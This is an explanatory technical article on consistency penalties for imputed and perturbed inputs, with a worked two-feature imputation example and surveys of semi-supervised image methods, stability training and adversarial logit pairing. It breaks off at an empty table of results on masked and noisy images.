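# Representation consistency penalties for imputed and perturbed inputs

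## What a representation consistency penalty does to imputed inputs

A representation consistency penalty is a term in a neural network's training objective that makes the network respond in nearly the same way to two versions, or views, of one input. One view is usually the original. The other may be a noisy copy, a copy with some values hidden, or a copy in which an algorithm has replaced missing values with estimates. The network computes a vector of hidden activations, called a representation, from each view, and its last layers turn that vector into a prediction. The penalty grows with the distance between the two representations.

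The penalty is of practical interest because models often have to work with imputed inputs. Hospital records lack tests that nobody ordered and traffic sensors drop out, but most models need a value for every input. The imputed values are usually somewhat wrong. The penalty trains a network to react less to these errors, which sometimes improves its predictions on incomplete records. However, the hand calculation below includes cases where the penalty makes predictions worse on complete records and no better on incomplete ones.

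### How imputers go wrong

Imputation means filling in the missing parts of an input with estimated values, using a model or rule called an imputer. The crudest imputer uses the column's average. A better one predicts the missing value from the values that are present, for instance by linear regression. Even a perfect regression leaves an error, because the observed values rarely determine the missing one. Section 3.1, *How to generate multiple imputations*, of Stef van Buuren's online textbook uses household gas consumption as an example. The regression line gives the most likely value for a missing reading, but real readings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.86 cubic feet.

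An imputer can handle this scatter in two ways. It can fill in the conditional mean, which is the point on the line, or it can add random noise of the right size to that mean to draw a plausible value. *Predicting missing values. A good idea?* (Van Buuren, 2026) compares the two on simulated data with half of one variable missing. In the population with the weaker relationships, the conditional mean had a mean squared error of 0.40 and the random draw 0.80. The error doubled because the truth and the draw scatter independently around the same line with the same variance, so their difference has twice that variance. But the draws preserved the shape of the data. They reproduced the true standard deviation of 1.04, while conditional means shrank it to about 0.82 and raised a correlation of 0.48 to 0.60.

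For statisticians who want to estimate such quantities, the random draw is the better choice. *A Practical Guide to Modern Imputation* (Näf, 2026) gives a two-variable example in which a regression slope with a true value of 1 came out near 1.5 after conditional-mean imputation and near 1.03 after random draws. Section 2.6 of the textbook, *Imputation is not prediction*, even calls it harmful to select imputers by their closeness to the true values. But a faithful overall distribution doesn't help a network predict one patient's outcome if that patient's imputed value is further from the truth. *Imputation for Prediction* (Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2024) lists whether random draws or deterministic values serve prediction better as an open question.

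The errors also depend on why values are missing. Statisticians use Donald Rubin's 1976 classification, introduced in section 1.2 of the textbook, *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*. Values are missing completely at random (MCAR) if every case has the same chance of a missing value, as when a technician drops a tray of samples. They are missing at random (MAR), a somewhat misleading name, if the chance depends only on recorded values, as when a clinic that knows every patient's age measures bone density mostly in older patients. They are missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance depends on the unseen values themselves, as when people leave the income question blank because they earn a lot.

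Under MCAR, an imputer fitted to the observed cases is right on average about the missing ones. Under MNAR, it can be wrong in the same direction every time. For example, if people with high incomes tend not to report them, an imputer fitted to mostly modest incomes will fill in modest incomes for them. According to Le Morvan and Varoquaux, researchers generally assume that naturally occurring missing values are MNAR, and most imputation algorithms are not valid under MNAR.

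The pattern of missing values can also carry information. *Gradient Importance Learning for Incomplete Observations* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes two intensive-care patients, one with a bacterial infection and one with a viral infection. Doctors order different tests for them, so which results are missing hints at the diagnosis. A penalty that pulls the representation of an incomplete record towards that of a complete one discourages the model from using this hint.

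### From a wrong input to a wrong prediction

Let x be the original input, x̃ the imputed one and δ = x̃ − x the error, which is zero wherever the value was observed. For a small error, the network's output shifts by approximately Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of each output with respect to each input. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) uses this approximation to analyse the stability of classifiers. It implies that an imputation error changes the output in proportion to the size of the error and the steepness of the network in that direction. A better imputer reduces the size of the error, and a consistency penalty reduces the steepness.

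There is good evidence that imputation can do serious damage. Gao and colleagues removed 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the pixels from images of handwritten digits and used two generative imputers to restore them. As the share of missing pixels rose, some of the restored images were no longer recognisable as digits, which no downstream classifier can undo. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Missing Values*, used traffic readings with 40 per cent missing. A forecasting network did better on the incomplete series than on one that a separate imputation network had filled in.

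In tables of ordinary numerical data, by contrast, better imputation went with only slightly better prediction. Le Morvan and Varoquaux combined four imputers with three kinds of predictor on 19 regression datasets, after deleting 20 or 50 per cent of the values completely at random. They measured both imputation and prediction by R², the share of variance the estimates explain. A gain of 0.1 in imputation R² typically went with a gain of 0.01 or less in prediction R². For XGBoost, a strong predictor built from decision trees, moving from the worst imputer to the best raised imputation R² by about 0.3, which corresponded to a gain of roughly 0.0075 in prediction R². The association between imputation and prediction accuracy was more reliable when they replaced the real outcomes with linear functions of the inputs.

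These findings are compatible. In the tabular experiments, each predictor trained on data from the same imputer that it met in testing, so training could adjust its slopes to the imputation errors. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (Josse, Prost and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme case. If the same constant replaces a missing value in training and in use, a learning algorithm can identify the constant and so detect that the value is missing. A consistency penalty should therefore help most where the model has not adjusted to imputation, for example where a network trained on complete records later receives imputed ones. It should help less with a flexible model that has trained on imputed data all along.

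### The loss and the choices it leaves open

The general training objective is

task loss + λ · E‖h(x) − h(x̃)‖²

Here h(x) is the representation of the original input, h(x̃) is the representation of the imputed or perturbed input, and E is an average over the training data and the random part of the imputation or perturbation. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the task loss, which measures prediction error. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) used an early form of this loss for images, with distorted copies instead of imputed ones. *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) states it for any representation and any distance. The formula leaves most of the design choices to the user.

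One has to choose which layer supplies h. Yang, Dong and colleagues suggest using everything before the final linear layer to compute it. If h is the output itself, the term becomes a prediction consistency penalty, which is a weaker constraint because the last layer can map different representations to the same output. Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011) gave an older argument for penalising the hidden layer in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*. They trained auto-encoders, networks that compress an input with an encoder and reconstruct it with a decoder, and afterwards kept only the encoder. They argued that a penalty on the reconstruction encourages stability in both the encoder and the decoder, so part of its effect is wasted on the decoder, which is discarded.

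A falling penalty doesn't prove that a network has become more stable, because the network can reduce the distance just by rescaling its representation. If it halves every entry and doubles the weights of the next layer, its predictions stay the same but the squared distance falls to a quarter. Rifai and colleagues prevented this by making the encoder and decoder share weights. In the image-ranking network of Zheng and colleagues, the representation has a fixed length, which also prevents it. A network could also reduce the penalty to zero by giving all inputs the same representation, a failure known as collapse, but the task loss discourages this.

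The penalty's effect also depends on which view is the target. If training adjusts both h(x) and h(x̃), they move towards each other, so the model's treatment of complete inputs changes along with that of imputed ones. Alternatively, training can hold h(x) fixed within each step and move only h(x̃) towards it. *On Data-Augmentation and Consistency-Based Semi-Supervised Learning* (Ghosh and Thiery, 2021) defines the penalty this way for predictions. In the worked example below, this choice determines whether the penalty does harm.

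x̃ may come from an imputer, from masking (deliberately hiding observed values) or from plain noise. Zheng and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise to every pixel, reasoning that training against one specific distortion does not protect against the others. When they applied the task loss to the noisy copies, the score of their image-ranking model fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 with moderate noise and 5,065 with strong noise. They therefore computed the task loss on clean images only and used the noisy copies only in the penalty.

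### What the penalty flattens

For small errors, the expansion that described the output applies to the representation as well. With J now the Jacobian of h,

h(x̃) = h(x + δ) ≈ h(x) + Jδ

and the penalty becomes approximately

E‖h(x) − h(x̃)‖² ≈ E‖Jδ‖² = E[tr(J Σ Jᵀ)]

where Σ is the average of δδᵀ for the given input, the matrix that records how large the errors are in each direction and how they go together, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Ghosh and Thiery derive this limit for small random perturbations in general. The penalty weights the squared slope of h in each direction by the typical squared error in that direction. Minimising it flattens h where the imputer makes large errors and leaves h nearly free elsewhere.

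Noise with the same variance in every direction penalizes sensitivity to all features equally, because the penalty is proportional to the sum of all squared entries of J. *There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data* (Athiwaratkun, Finzi and colleagues, 2018) shows this for network outputs. For a linear model, the penalty is ordinary weight decay. Rifai and colleagues put the same sum, taken over the hidden representation, into their training objective and treated flatness and invariance as the same thing. With an imputer, by contrast, a feature that is never missing adds nothing to the penalty, and a feature that the others determine almost exactly adds almost nothing, however often it is missing. The penalty falls on features that are often missing and hard to predict from the others, and those may well be the ones that matter most to the task.

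Σ also includes any systematic bias, because it averages squared errors rather than squared deviations from the average error. If an imputer always underestimates income, the penalty makes the network less sensitive to income. It does not train the network to add back the shortfall, which would often be the better correction.

The expansion is accurate only for small changes in the input. *Representation Learning* (2012) notes that penalties on the Jacobian itself encourage robustness only to infinitesimal changes. Ghosh and Thiery give the example of an image that shifts sideways, where a straight-line approximation in pixel values fails for all but the tiniest shifts. Imputation errors are often large, and for an image with half its pixels missing, J at the original is a poor predictor of h at the filled-in version. The consistency penalty does not depend on the approximation, since it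 compares h at the two actual points, but interpreting it as a flattening of slopes becomes less accurate when the errors are large.

### A worked example with two features

Take two features x1 and x2, each with mean zero and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8. The outcome is y = x1 + x2. The second feature splits into a part that the first one predicts and a remainder e that is unrelated to it:

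x2 = 0.8·x1 + e, with Var(e) = 0.36

so that y = 1.8·x1 + e. Any linear model of the two features has the form a·x1 + b·e, where b is its weight on x2. Let this expression be both the representation and the prediction, which shuts the rescaling loophole. The best value of a is 1.8 in every case below, and everything turns on b.

Now x2 goes missing completely at random, and the imputer draws a plausible value. It keeps 0.8·x1 and replaces e with an independent draw e′ of the same variance. Three quantities follow:

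- squared error on complete inputs: 0.36·(1 − b)²
- squared error on imputed inputs: 0.36·(1 + b²)
- penalty, the average of (b·e − b·e′)²: 0.72·b²

Training on complete labelled data alone gives b = 1, with zero error on complete inputs and an error of 0.72 on imputed ones. Half of that error is unavoidable because x1 contains no information about e. The other half comes from the model's response to e′, which is pure noise. With the penalty added at λ = 1, training minimises 0.36·(1 − b)² + 0.72·b², and the minimum is at b = 1/3.

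| Training | b | Error on complete inputs | Error on imputed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete labelled data, no penalty | 1 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Complete labelled data, penalty with λ = 1 | 1/3 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Labelled training on both views equally, no penalty | 1/2 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Model with a missingness indicator | 1 if observed, 0 if imputed | 0 | 0.36 |

The penalty removes most of the avoidable error on imputed inputs but increases the error on complete ones. Labelled training on both views has a similar effect, and its average error is slightly lower (0.27 against 0.28) if complete and imputed inputs are equally common. The two methods are similar because the penalty leads to b = 1/(1 + 2λ), which is also the result of labelled training in which the imputed copies count 2λ times as much as the complete ones. *A Data-Augmentation Is Worth A Thousand Samples* (2022) has a more general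 result of this kind. Training a linear model on infinitely many perturbed copies amounts to adding an explicit penalty on its weights. For nonlinear models and small perturbations, the penalty applies to the Jacobian instead.

The missingness indicator, an extra input that marks which values were missing, beats both. The best b is 1 for complete inputs and 0 for imputed inputs, and a model without the indicator has to use one compromise value for the two. The indicator helps even though it carries no information about y, since the values here are missing completely at random (MCAR). Le Morvan and Varoquaux also found that the indicator generally improved predictions on real tables, even under MCAR. They suggest that it acts as a switch between functions. A shuffled indicator, which showed how many values were missing but not which ones, made predictions worse, except with XGBoost, where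 it had no effect.

The example also shows why λ cannot be arbitrarily large. Yang, Dong and colleagues call a perturbation label-invariant if the distribution of the answer is the same given the perturbed input as given the original. An unlimited λ is reasonable for label-invariant perturbations, but λ has to be finite for others. Imputing a feature that matters to the answer is not label-invariant. In the example, the best prediction is x1 + x2 given the complete input but 1.8·x1 given the imputed one. As λ grows, b goes to zero, and the model eventually stops using the remainder e even when x2 is available.

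If only the imputer changes, and it now fills in the conditional mean, zero replaces e. The imputer then adds no noise, so on imputed inputs the model predicts 1.8·x1 with an error of 0.36, whatever b is. But the penalty still equals 0.36·b², because h(x) contains b·e and h(x̃) does not. With λ = 1 the minimum moves to b = 1/2, which raises the error on complete inputs by 0.09 without reducing it on imputed ones.

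Holding h(x) fixed as the target changes both results. With random draws and λ = 1, b settles at 1/2 instead of 1/3. With the conditional mean, the side that training can still change is 1.8·x1, which does not depend on b, so b stays at 1 and the penalty neither harms nor helps. This seems a strong reason to freeze the clean side when using such a penalty with a deterministic imputer.

The example makes simplifications that affect its results. It uses a linear model, whereas imputing the conditional mean can bias the predictions of a nonlinear one. If the outcome were the square of x2, a model that had learned to square its input would predict too low by 0.36 on average, because the square of a mean is smaller than the mean of the squares. The imputers in the example are also unbiased given x1. An imputer that filled in the overall mean of x2, which is zero, would raise the error of the unpenalised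 model from 0.72 to 1.00.

The third simplification, an unlimited supply of labels, probably hides the best argument for the penalty. Yang, Dong and colleagues analyse linear regression with N labelled samples, d features, noise of variance σ² and label-invariant perturbations of d_aug dimensions. Enforcing exact consistency leaves an excess error of (d − d_aug)·σ²/N. Labelled training on the perturbed copies leaves (d − d_aug + d′)·σ²/N, where d′ lies between 0 and d_aug and depends on the perturbation. In their example with 30 features, 50 samples and noise of variance 1, perturbing 25 dimensions gives an excess error of 0.10 under the constraint and between 0.10 and 0.60 under labelled training. The constraint removes dimensions from the problem, while labelled training still has to estimate them from noisy labels. They also tried perturbations that change the label somewhat, and a well-chosen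 finite λ (3.2 in one experiment) still beat labelled training. The penalty can also use unlabelled inputs, which labelled training cannot.

### Comparing with an original that nobody has

All of this assumes that x is available. When a value is truly missing, there is no h(x) to compare with, and δ cannot be computed. Yang, Hu and colleagues object to imputing before forecasting mainly because there is no ground truth, which is just as much of an obstacle to a consistency penalty.

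The usual workaround is to create new gaps. Yang, Hu and colleagues take a series that already has missing readings, hide a further 10 per cent of the observed time points, add noise to the observed readings, and penalise the squared distance between the representations of the two versions. *Posterior Consistency for Missing Data in Variational Autoencoders* (2023) applies a similar idea to generative models that impute. Even the more complete version in each pair has gaps, so the network learns to keep its representations stable as more readings go missing. This is related to, but different from, stability between complete and incomplete inputs.

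The artificial gaps may also have a different missingness mechanism from the real ones. Näf points out that deleting observed values can turn a MAR mechanism into an MNAR one. For example, if whether bone density is missing depends only on recorded age, and some of the ages are deleted, the gap in bone density then depends on an unobserved value for those patients. In terms of the expansion, the penalty flattens h in the directions of the imputer's errors on the artificial gaps, and its errors on the real gaps may have different directions. If only rich people skip the income question, hiding the incomes of people who answered it prepares the model poorly for the incomes that are really missing. *Posterior Consistency for Missing Data in Variational Autoencoders* still reports better imputation on MNAR data, even though the additional gaps were completely random. The best rate of artificial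 hiding was close to the real missing rate.

The other way around the obstacle is to compare whole distributions instead of pairs. Wang and Shahrampour (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Measure Consistency Regularization for Partially Observed Data*, study imputers trained on a mix of complete and partial records. They add a penalty to the ordinary error on the complete records, based on how much the imputed records as a group differ from the complete ones. The penalty measures the largest difference in average output that a second network can produce between the two sets. The method assumes that the features present in both sets follow the same distribution, which is often untrue when data are missing in practice. Under ideal conditions, the penalty never raises the upper bound on estimation error and can lower it, but imperfect training or mismatched data can cancel this advantage.

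Matching distributions is a different goal from matching each imputed input to its original, as the two-feature example shows. The random-draw imputer gives (x1, x2) exactly the right joint distribution, so a comparison of distributions would show no difference from real data, even though the imputed values have a mean squared error of 0.72. The conditional-mean imputer halves that error to 0.36 but matches the real distribution less well, because its values for x2 have a variance of 0.64, while real values have a variance of 1. Matching distributions can therefore make imputed values more realistic without making the network that receives them less sensitive to individual errors.

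## Image classifiers trained to agree under random transformations

Researchers working with images usually have the complete original and create altered copies of it, so both views are available. Much of the early work on consistency penalties used images, mainly to reduce the need for labels. Labelling takes human time, while unlabelled photographs are nearly free. A penalty on disagreement between two views of a photograph needs no label, so it suits semi-supervised learning, in which a network trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones.

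### Several passes through one network

Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen (2016), in *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, started from the observation that a network in training often gives different answers for the same image. Augmentation shifts, rotates or otherwise distorts the image before it enters the network. Dropout switches off a random selection of hidden units, and random pooling varies how the network condenses neighbouring activations into one. The image belongs to the same class throughout, so the predictions ought to agree. They sent each image x through the network n times and added up the squared differences between all pairs of predictions:

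L_TS = Σ_{j<k} ‖f_j(T_j(x)) − f_k(T_k(x))‖²

T_j is the random transformation on pass j, and f_j is the network with that pass's dropout and pooling. The network outputs a vector with one entry per class. TS stands for transformation/stability, a prediction consistency penalty.

The sum over pairs equals n times the sum of squared distances from the average prediction. The penalty therefore pulls all n predictions towards their average, even if that average is wrong. Sajjadi and colleagues used four or five passes, which give six or ten pairs. On handwritten digits they tried up to ten passes and saw no improvement beyond five.

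Collapse is possible here too, for example if every image gets one tenth for each of ten classes. To discourage this, they added a mutual-exclusivity loss from their own earlier work:

L_ME = −Σ_j Σ_k f_jk · Π_{l≠k} (1 − f_jl)

Here f_jk is the entry for class k on pass j. For a single pass, the loss reaches its minimum of −1 when one entry is 1 and all the others are 0. If there are ten entries and each is 0.1, the loss is −0.9⁹, or about −0.39, so it favours a definite choice. The network could still minimise both losses by making the same definite choice for every image, and only the labelled examples rule that out. In most experiments L_TS had a weight of 1 and L_ME a weight of 0.1.

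The table gives the error rates that Sajjadi and colleagues measured with and without the two losses. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains digits from house numbers, NORB contains stereo images of objects in six classes, and CIFAR-10 contains tiny photographs in ten classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and its error rate is the share of images for which the correct class is not among the network's top five predictions.

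| Data set | Labels used | Labelled data only | With both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 5.44% | 0.55% |
| MNIST | all 60,000 | 0.32% | 0.27% |
| SVHN | 1% | 12.25% | 6.03% |
| SVHN | all | 2.28% | 2.22% |
| NORB | 1% | 10.01% | 2.15% |
| NORB | all | 1.63% | 1.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 13.60% | 11.29% |
| ImageNet | 10% | 45.91% | 39.84% |

On MNIST with 100 labels, the stability penalty alone reduced the error to 0.76 per cent and the mutual-exclusivity loss alone reduced it to 3.92 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the stability penalty. The MNIST, SVHN and NORB figures in the table come from experiments without image transformations, in which the views differed only because of dropout and random pooling. In separate experiments on SVHN and NORB, Sajjadi and colleagues used only random crops and rotations, and again found large gains when labels were scarce.

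With all the labels, the gain nearly disappears on these three data sets. CIFAR-100 is an exception. With all 50,000 labels, the two losses reduced the error to 21.43 per cent, from a previous best of 23.82 per cent with the same network design. But CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, which leaves only 500 labels per class, so labels may still have been scarce.

### The missing theory

The paper offers no theory to explain these results. In the published NIPS reviews (2016), the first reviewer called the experiments the paper's stronger side and objected to its "lack of some form of theoretical justification, derivation or discussion". The reviewer understood why a classifier should make the same prediction on a transformed image. Dropout seemed different to the reviewer because each pass uses a different sub-network, and forcing the sub-networks to agree might cancel the randomness that makes dropout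 useful.

In *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles*, Bachman, Alsharif and Precup (2014) studied collections of networks generated by perturbing one parent network with random noise, with dropout as the main example. For logistic regression, they showed that a penalty on the difference between predictions with and without dropout equals the penalty that dropout training imposes implicitly, provided the noise averages out to zero. They then trained a deeper network on MNIST, computing the label loss without dropout and applying dropout only in the agreement penalty. Its error was 1.08 per cent, compared with 1.05 per cent for ordinary dropout. Agreement between sub-networks thus seems to reproduce the benefit of dropout.

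The first reviewer also criticised the comparison with ladder networks, an earlier method that reconstructs clean activations from noisy ones, because the two methods had different baselines. On CIFAR-10, the ladder network reduced error from 23.33 per cent with labelled data only to 20.40 per cent, while Sajjadi and colleagues' losses reduced it from 13.60 to 11.29 per cent. The reviewer suggested comparing relative reductions, which are 13 per cent for the ladder network and 17 per cent for the new losses.

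Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, noted that the 13.60 per cent baseline was already better than any earlier semi-supervised result, and credited this to heavy augmentation and random pooling. Their Π-model is a special case of the same loss with two passes. Under milder augmentation, it reduced the CIFAR-10 error from 34.85 to 12.36 per cent with the same number of labels. The penalty apparently reduces error much less when ordinary training already includes a lot of random variation.

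### From agreement to confident labels

Laine and Aila raised the weight of the penalty slowly from zero over the first 80 rounds of training, because with a faster increase the network easily got stuck in a solution that did not classify the images meaningfully. Their second method, temporal ensembling, replaces one of the two passes with a running average of the network's earlier predictions for the same image. This average stays fixed within each round and serves as the teacher, meaning the target that the current network is trained to match. Temporal ensembling roughly halved the training time and reduced the error on SVHN with 500 labels from 6.65 to 5.12 per cent.

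Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, trace the idea of consistency training to Bachman and colleagues and credit the two 2016 papers with making it popular. FixMatch treats its two views differently. The network first sees a weakly changed copy, which is only flipped or shifted. If it gives one class a probability of at least 0.95, that class becomes the label for a strongly distorted copy of the same image. For one unlabelled image, the loss is

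L_u = 1[max q ≥ 0.95] · H(q̂, p)

where q is the prediction on the weak copy, q̂ is its top class as a hard label, p is the prediction on the strong copy and H is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A hard label makes a separate mutual-exclusivity loss unnecessary, since a flat prediction can't match it. Few predictions pass the threshold early in training, which may be why FixMatch also worked without a slow increase in the penalty's weight.

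Sohn and colleagues re-ran the older methods in the same code as FixMatch. With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, the Π-model had an error of 54.26 per cent and FixMatch 5.07 per cent. They also varied FixMatch's components on one set of 250 labels, where the standard version had an error of 4.84 per cent. A low confidence threshold added more than 1.5 percentage points, which suggests that having reliable labels matters more than having many. When they replaced the strong distortions with weak ones, accuracy peaked at 45 per cent and then fell to 12 per cent, close to guessing. The strong distortions include Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image, much like a block of missing pixels. Removing it raised the error to 6.15 per cent.

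FixMatch's accuracy depends heavily on which few images are labelled. With one labelled image per class, median accuracy was 78 per cent when these images were the most typical of their classes. When they were outliers, accuracy was 10 per cent, no better than chance.

*Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning* (2024) gives a theoretical analysis of FixMatch on idealised images in which several features can identify each class. FixMatch learns all of these features, while supervised training learns only some. Both methods perfectly classify images that contain several features, but on images with only one, supervised training gets about half right and FixMatch nearly all. The proof relies on assumptions about the data and the strong distortions, but the result suggests why such training could help with incomplete inputs. If one feature is missing, the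 network can use another.

### Consistency penalties after large-scale pretraining

These methods were mostly designed for networks that start from random weights. Today's image classifiers usually start from a network pretrained on millions of images, which has weakened the case for consistency training. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested FixMatch and three of its successors with the pretrained networks CLIP and DINOv2, using six data sets and two label counts for each. Fine-tuning all the weights on only the few labelled images matched or beat the semi-supervised methods.

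They then tried two ways of training only a small number of added weights. In all four combinations of pretrained network and tuning method, FixMatch's average accuracy was 1.9 to 8.4 percentage points lower than that of training on the labels alone. SoftMatch, a successor, did better than training on the labels alone with CLIP but worse with DINOv2. FixMatch's effect depended heavily on the number of labels. On satellite images with two labels per class, it improved accuracy in all four combinations, but with one label per class it reduced accuracy in three of them, in one case from 47.0 to 26.4 per cent.

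Zhang and colleagues suspect that noisy training signals from unlabelled images damage what the network learned in pretraining. The distortions may also be unsuitable for some tasks. In a depth-estimation task with four classes and five labels per class, FixMatch reduced one DINOv2 model's accuracy from 46.7 to 14.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Some distortions that leave an object's name unchanged could well change how far away it appears. This explanation is speculative, though, and results were mixed on a counting task, where blanking out part of an image could also change the answer.

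In their own, simpler remedy, several fine-tuned networks vote on a label for each unlabelled image, and a fresh copy of the pretrained network trains on the votes, without a confidence threshold. With both pretrained networks and both tuning methods, average accuracies were 60.5 to 61.5 per cent, higher than with any of the consistency methods.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation*, write that modern methods still use consistency but usually combine it with labels that the model generates itself. They see the main difficulty now as adapting a good representation reliably rather than learning one from scratch. They freeze the pretrained network and sort unlabelled images into three groups by confidence, each of which trains its own small set of added weights. Confident predictions serve as hard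 labels, as in FixMatch. For images in the middle group, the prediction on the strongly transformed copy has to match the full set of probabilities from the weakly transformed copy, which is treated as a fixed target. This is the only group with a consistency penalty in the older sense, where the target keeps its uncertainty. For low-confidence images, training discourages the network from committing to its top guess.

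### From predictions to hidden features

All these penalties act on predictions, but penalties on hidden layers are just as old. Bachman and colleagues' general penalty was a weighted sum of disagreements over the hidden layers and the output. Zheng and colleagues' stability training applied the idea to large image networks and to everyday damage such as compression. Its loss adds a weighted penalty on noisy copies to the task loss on clean images. For finding similar images, the penalty is the Euclidean distance between the 64 features of the clean image and those of its noisy copy, and the task loss requires an image to be closer to a similar image than to a less similar one by a set margin. For classification, the penalty compares predicted probabilities using cross-entropy, so only the similarity model matches features. To save computation, Zheng and colleagues added the penalty only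 at the end of training and adjusted only the last layers, which they reported worked as well as training the whole network with it.

Stability training made the features more stable. Across 650,000 images, the distance between the features of the original and those of a JPEG copy at quality 50 was below 0.1 for 76 per cent of pairs before stability training and 86 per cent after. The model also became better at recognising near-duplicates among compressed, shrunken and cropped images. At a precision of 98 per cent, its recall on compressed duplicates rose by 3 percentage points.

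The gain in classification accuracy was larger on more degraded images. Accuracy on clean ImageNet images barely changed, from 77.8 to 77.9 per cent, but on severely compressed images (JPEG quality 10) it rose from 61.1 to 67.9 per cent.

The ranking scores, which count correctly ordered image triplets minus incorrectly ordered ones, are less uniform:

| Test images | Without stability training | With stability training |
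|---|---|---|
| Original | 7,312 | 7,368 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 7,286 | 7,360 |
| Thumbnails | 7,160 | 7,172 |
| Crops | 7,298 | 7,322 |

Stability training improved every score, but it narrowed the gap between damaged and original images only for JPEG compression, from 26 points to 8. The gap grew from 152 points to 196 for thumbnails and from 14 to 46 for crops. Zheng and colleagues observe that compression produces relatively unstructured errors, while resizing and cropping produce errors that follow the edges in the image. The network had trained on unstructured noise, which would explain why it became less sensitive mainly to compression. However, these differences are small, and the scores come without error margins.

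### Adversarial logit pairing

A more serious failure came from work on adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker changes slightly to cause a wrong prediction. The usual defence, adversarial training, generates such images during training and trains the network to predict their correct labels. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, argued that this leaves out useful information about how an attacked picture of a cat resembles the specific picture it was made from. They added a penalty on the squared distance between the logits of the clean and attacked images, where logits are the scores that a classifier turns into probabilities in its final step.

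Kannan and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the network's weights, aimed for a specific wrong class and could change each pixel by up to 16 on a scale of 255. The attack alters the image in small steps, each following the slope of the network's loss. Under such attacks, networks given adversarial training had an accuracy of 3.9 per cent on ImageNet, and adding logit pairing raised it to 27.9 per cent. Kannan and colleagues regarded this as a large advance and suggested pairing hidden features next, but none of their ImageNet attacks took more than ten steps.

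In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the released ImageNet model within the same pixel limit but allowed up to 1,000 steps. The model's accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, and it predicted the attacker's chosen wrong class in 98.6 per cent of cases. Plots of the loss around individual test images showed that logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface bumpier. The attack needed more steps to succeed, but the network was hardly more robust than one with ordinary training.

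Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) also pointed out that the re-evaluation had attacked a model trained without adversarial training, although Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining adversarial training with logit pairing. Mosbach and colleagues therefore tested more combinations, using longer attacks from many random starting points. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the accuracy of a released model fell from 31.8 per cent under a ten-step attack to 3.6 per cent under the strongest attack.

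Pairing still helped somewhat when Mosbach and colleagues combined it with adversarial training. When half the training images were clean and half were attacked, pairing raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 9.4 to 13.5 per cent. When all were attacked, it added only 0.2 percentage points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 4.2 points. The researchers were not sure that even these gains were real, since a stronger attack might remove them.

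As a control in one of the original experiments, Kannan and colleagues paired the logits of randomly chosen clean images, which usually belonged to different classes. To their surprise, this also appeared to make the network robust. The result should have raised suspicion, because random pairing taught the network nothing about which images belong together. They guessed that the network had learned to produce smaller logits, which would be much like the rescaling loophole in representation penalties. When Mosbach and colleagues tested random pairing on MNIST, accuracy was 62.4 per cent under a standard attack and 4.1 per cent under the strongest one.

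The limit on pixel changes was the same in all these tests, but the longer attacks found damaging images that the shorter ones had missed. A small penalty shows only that the network responds consistently to the kinds of perturbed images used in training. It may still react strongly to other perturbations of the same size. Training and testing with the same imputer and the same pattern of missing values would be the equivalent mistake for imputed data. A fairer test would also use other imputers, more missing values and a different missingness mechanism.

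Consistency penalties may work better against imputation errors than against adversarial perturbations, because no attacker is choosing the worst case. *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff, 2019) compared stability training on ImageNet with data augmentation, which applies the task loss to distorted copies of the images. Networks trained with stability training were consistently more robust to types and strengths of distortion not used in training.

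## Matching clean and damaged images by contrast or by distance

The penalties described so far compare the damaged image only with its own original. A contrastive loss also compares it with other images and trains the network to tell them apart. In *Inverse Problems Leveraging Pre-trained Contrastive Representations*, Ravula, Jordan and colleagues (2021) tried both approaches on images with most of their pixels missing. Removing 90 per cent of an image's pixels resembles missing data more closely than compression or mild noise does.

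### A student for damaged images

Ravula and colleagues made two copies of the image encoder from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions. The teacher copy stays frozen and receives the clean image. The student copy receives a distorted version of the same image and learns, without labels, to produce a representation similar to the teacher's. They then froze the student and trained a linear classifier on its representations of distorted images.

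They used ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and about 127,000 training images, and trained a separate student for each of eight distortions. Three were masks that set a random 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the pixels to zero, which amounts to imputing a constant. The others were three levels of Gaussian noise and two of blur. As a baseline, they took a network of the same size, already trained to classify the full ImageNet, and fine-tuned all its weights on labelled distorted images.

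The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly. The "original CLIP" results come from training only a linear classifier on the frozen CLIP representations of the distorted images.

| Distortion | Original CLIP | End-to-end fine-tuning | Student, all labels | Student, 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
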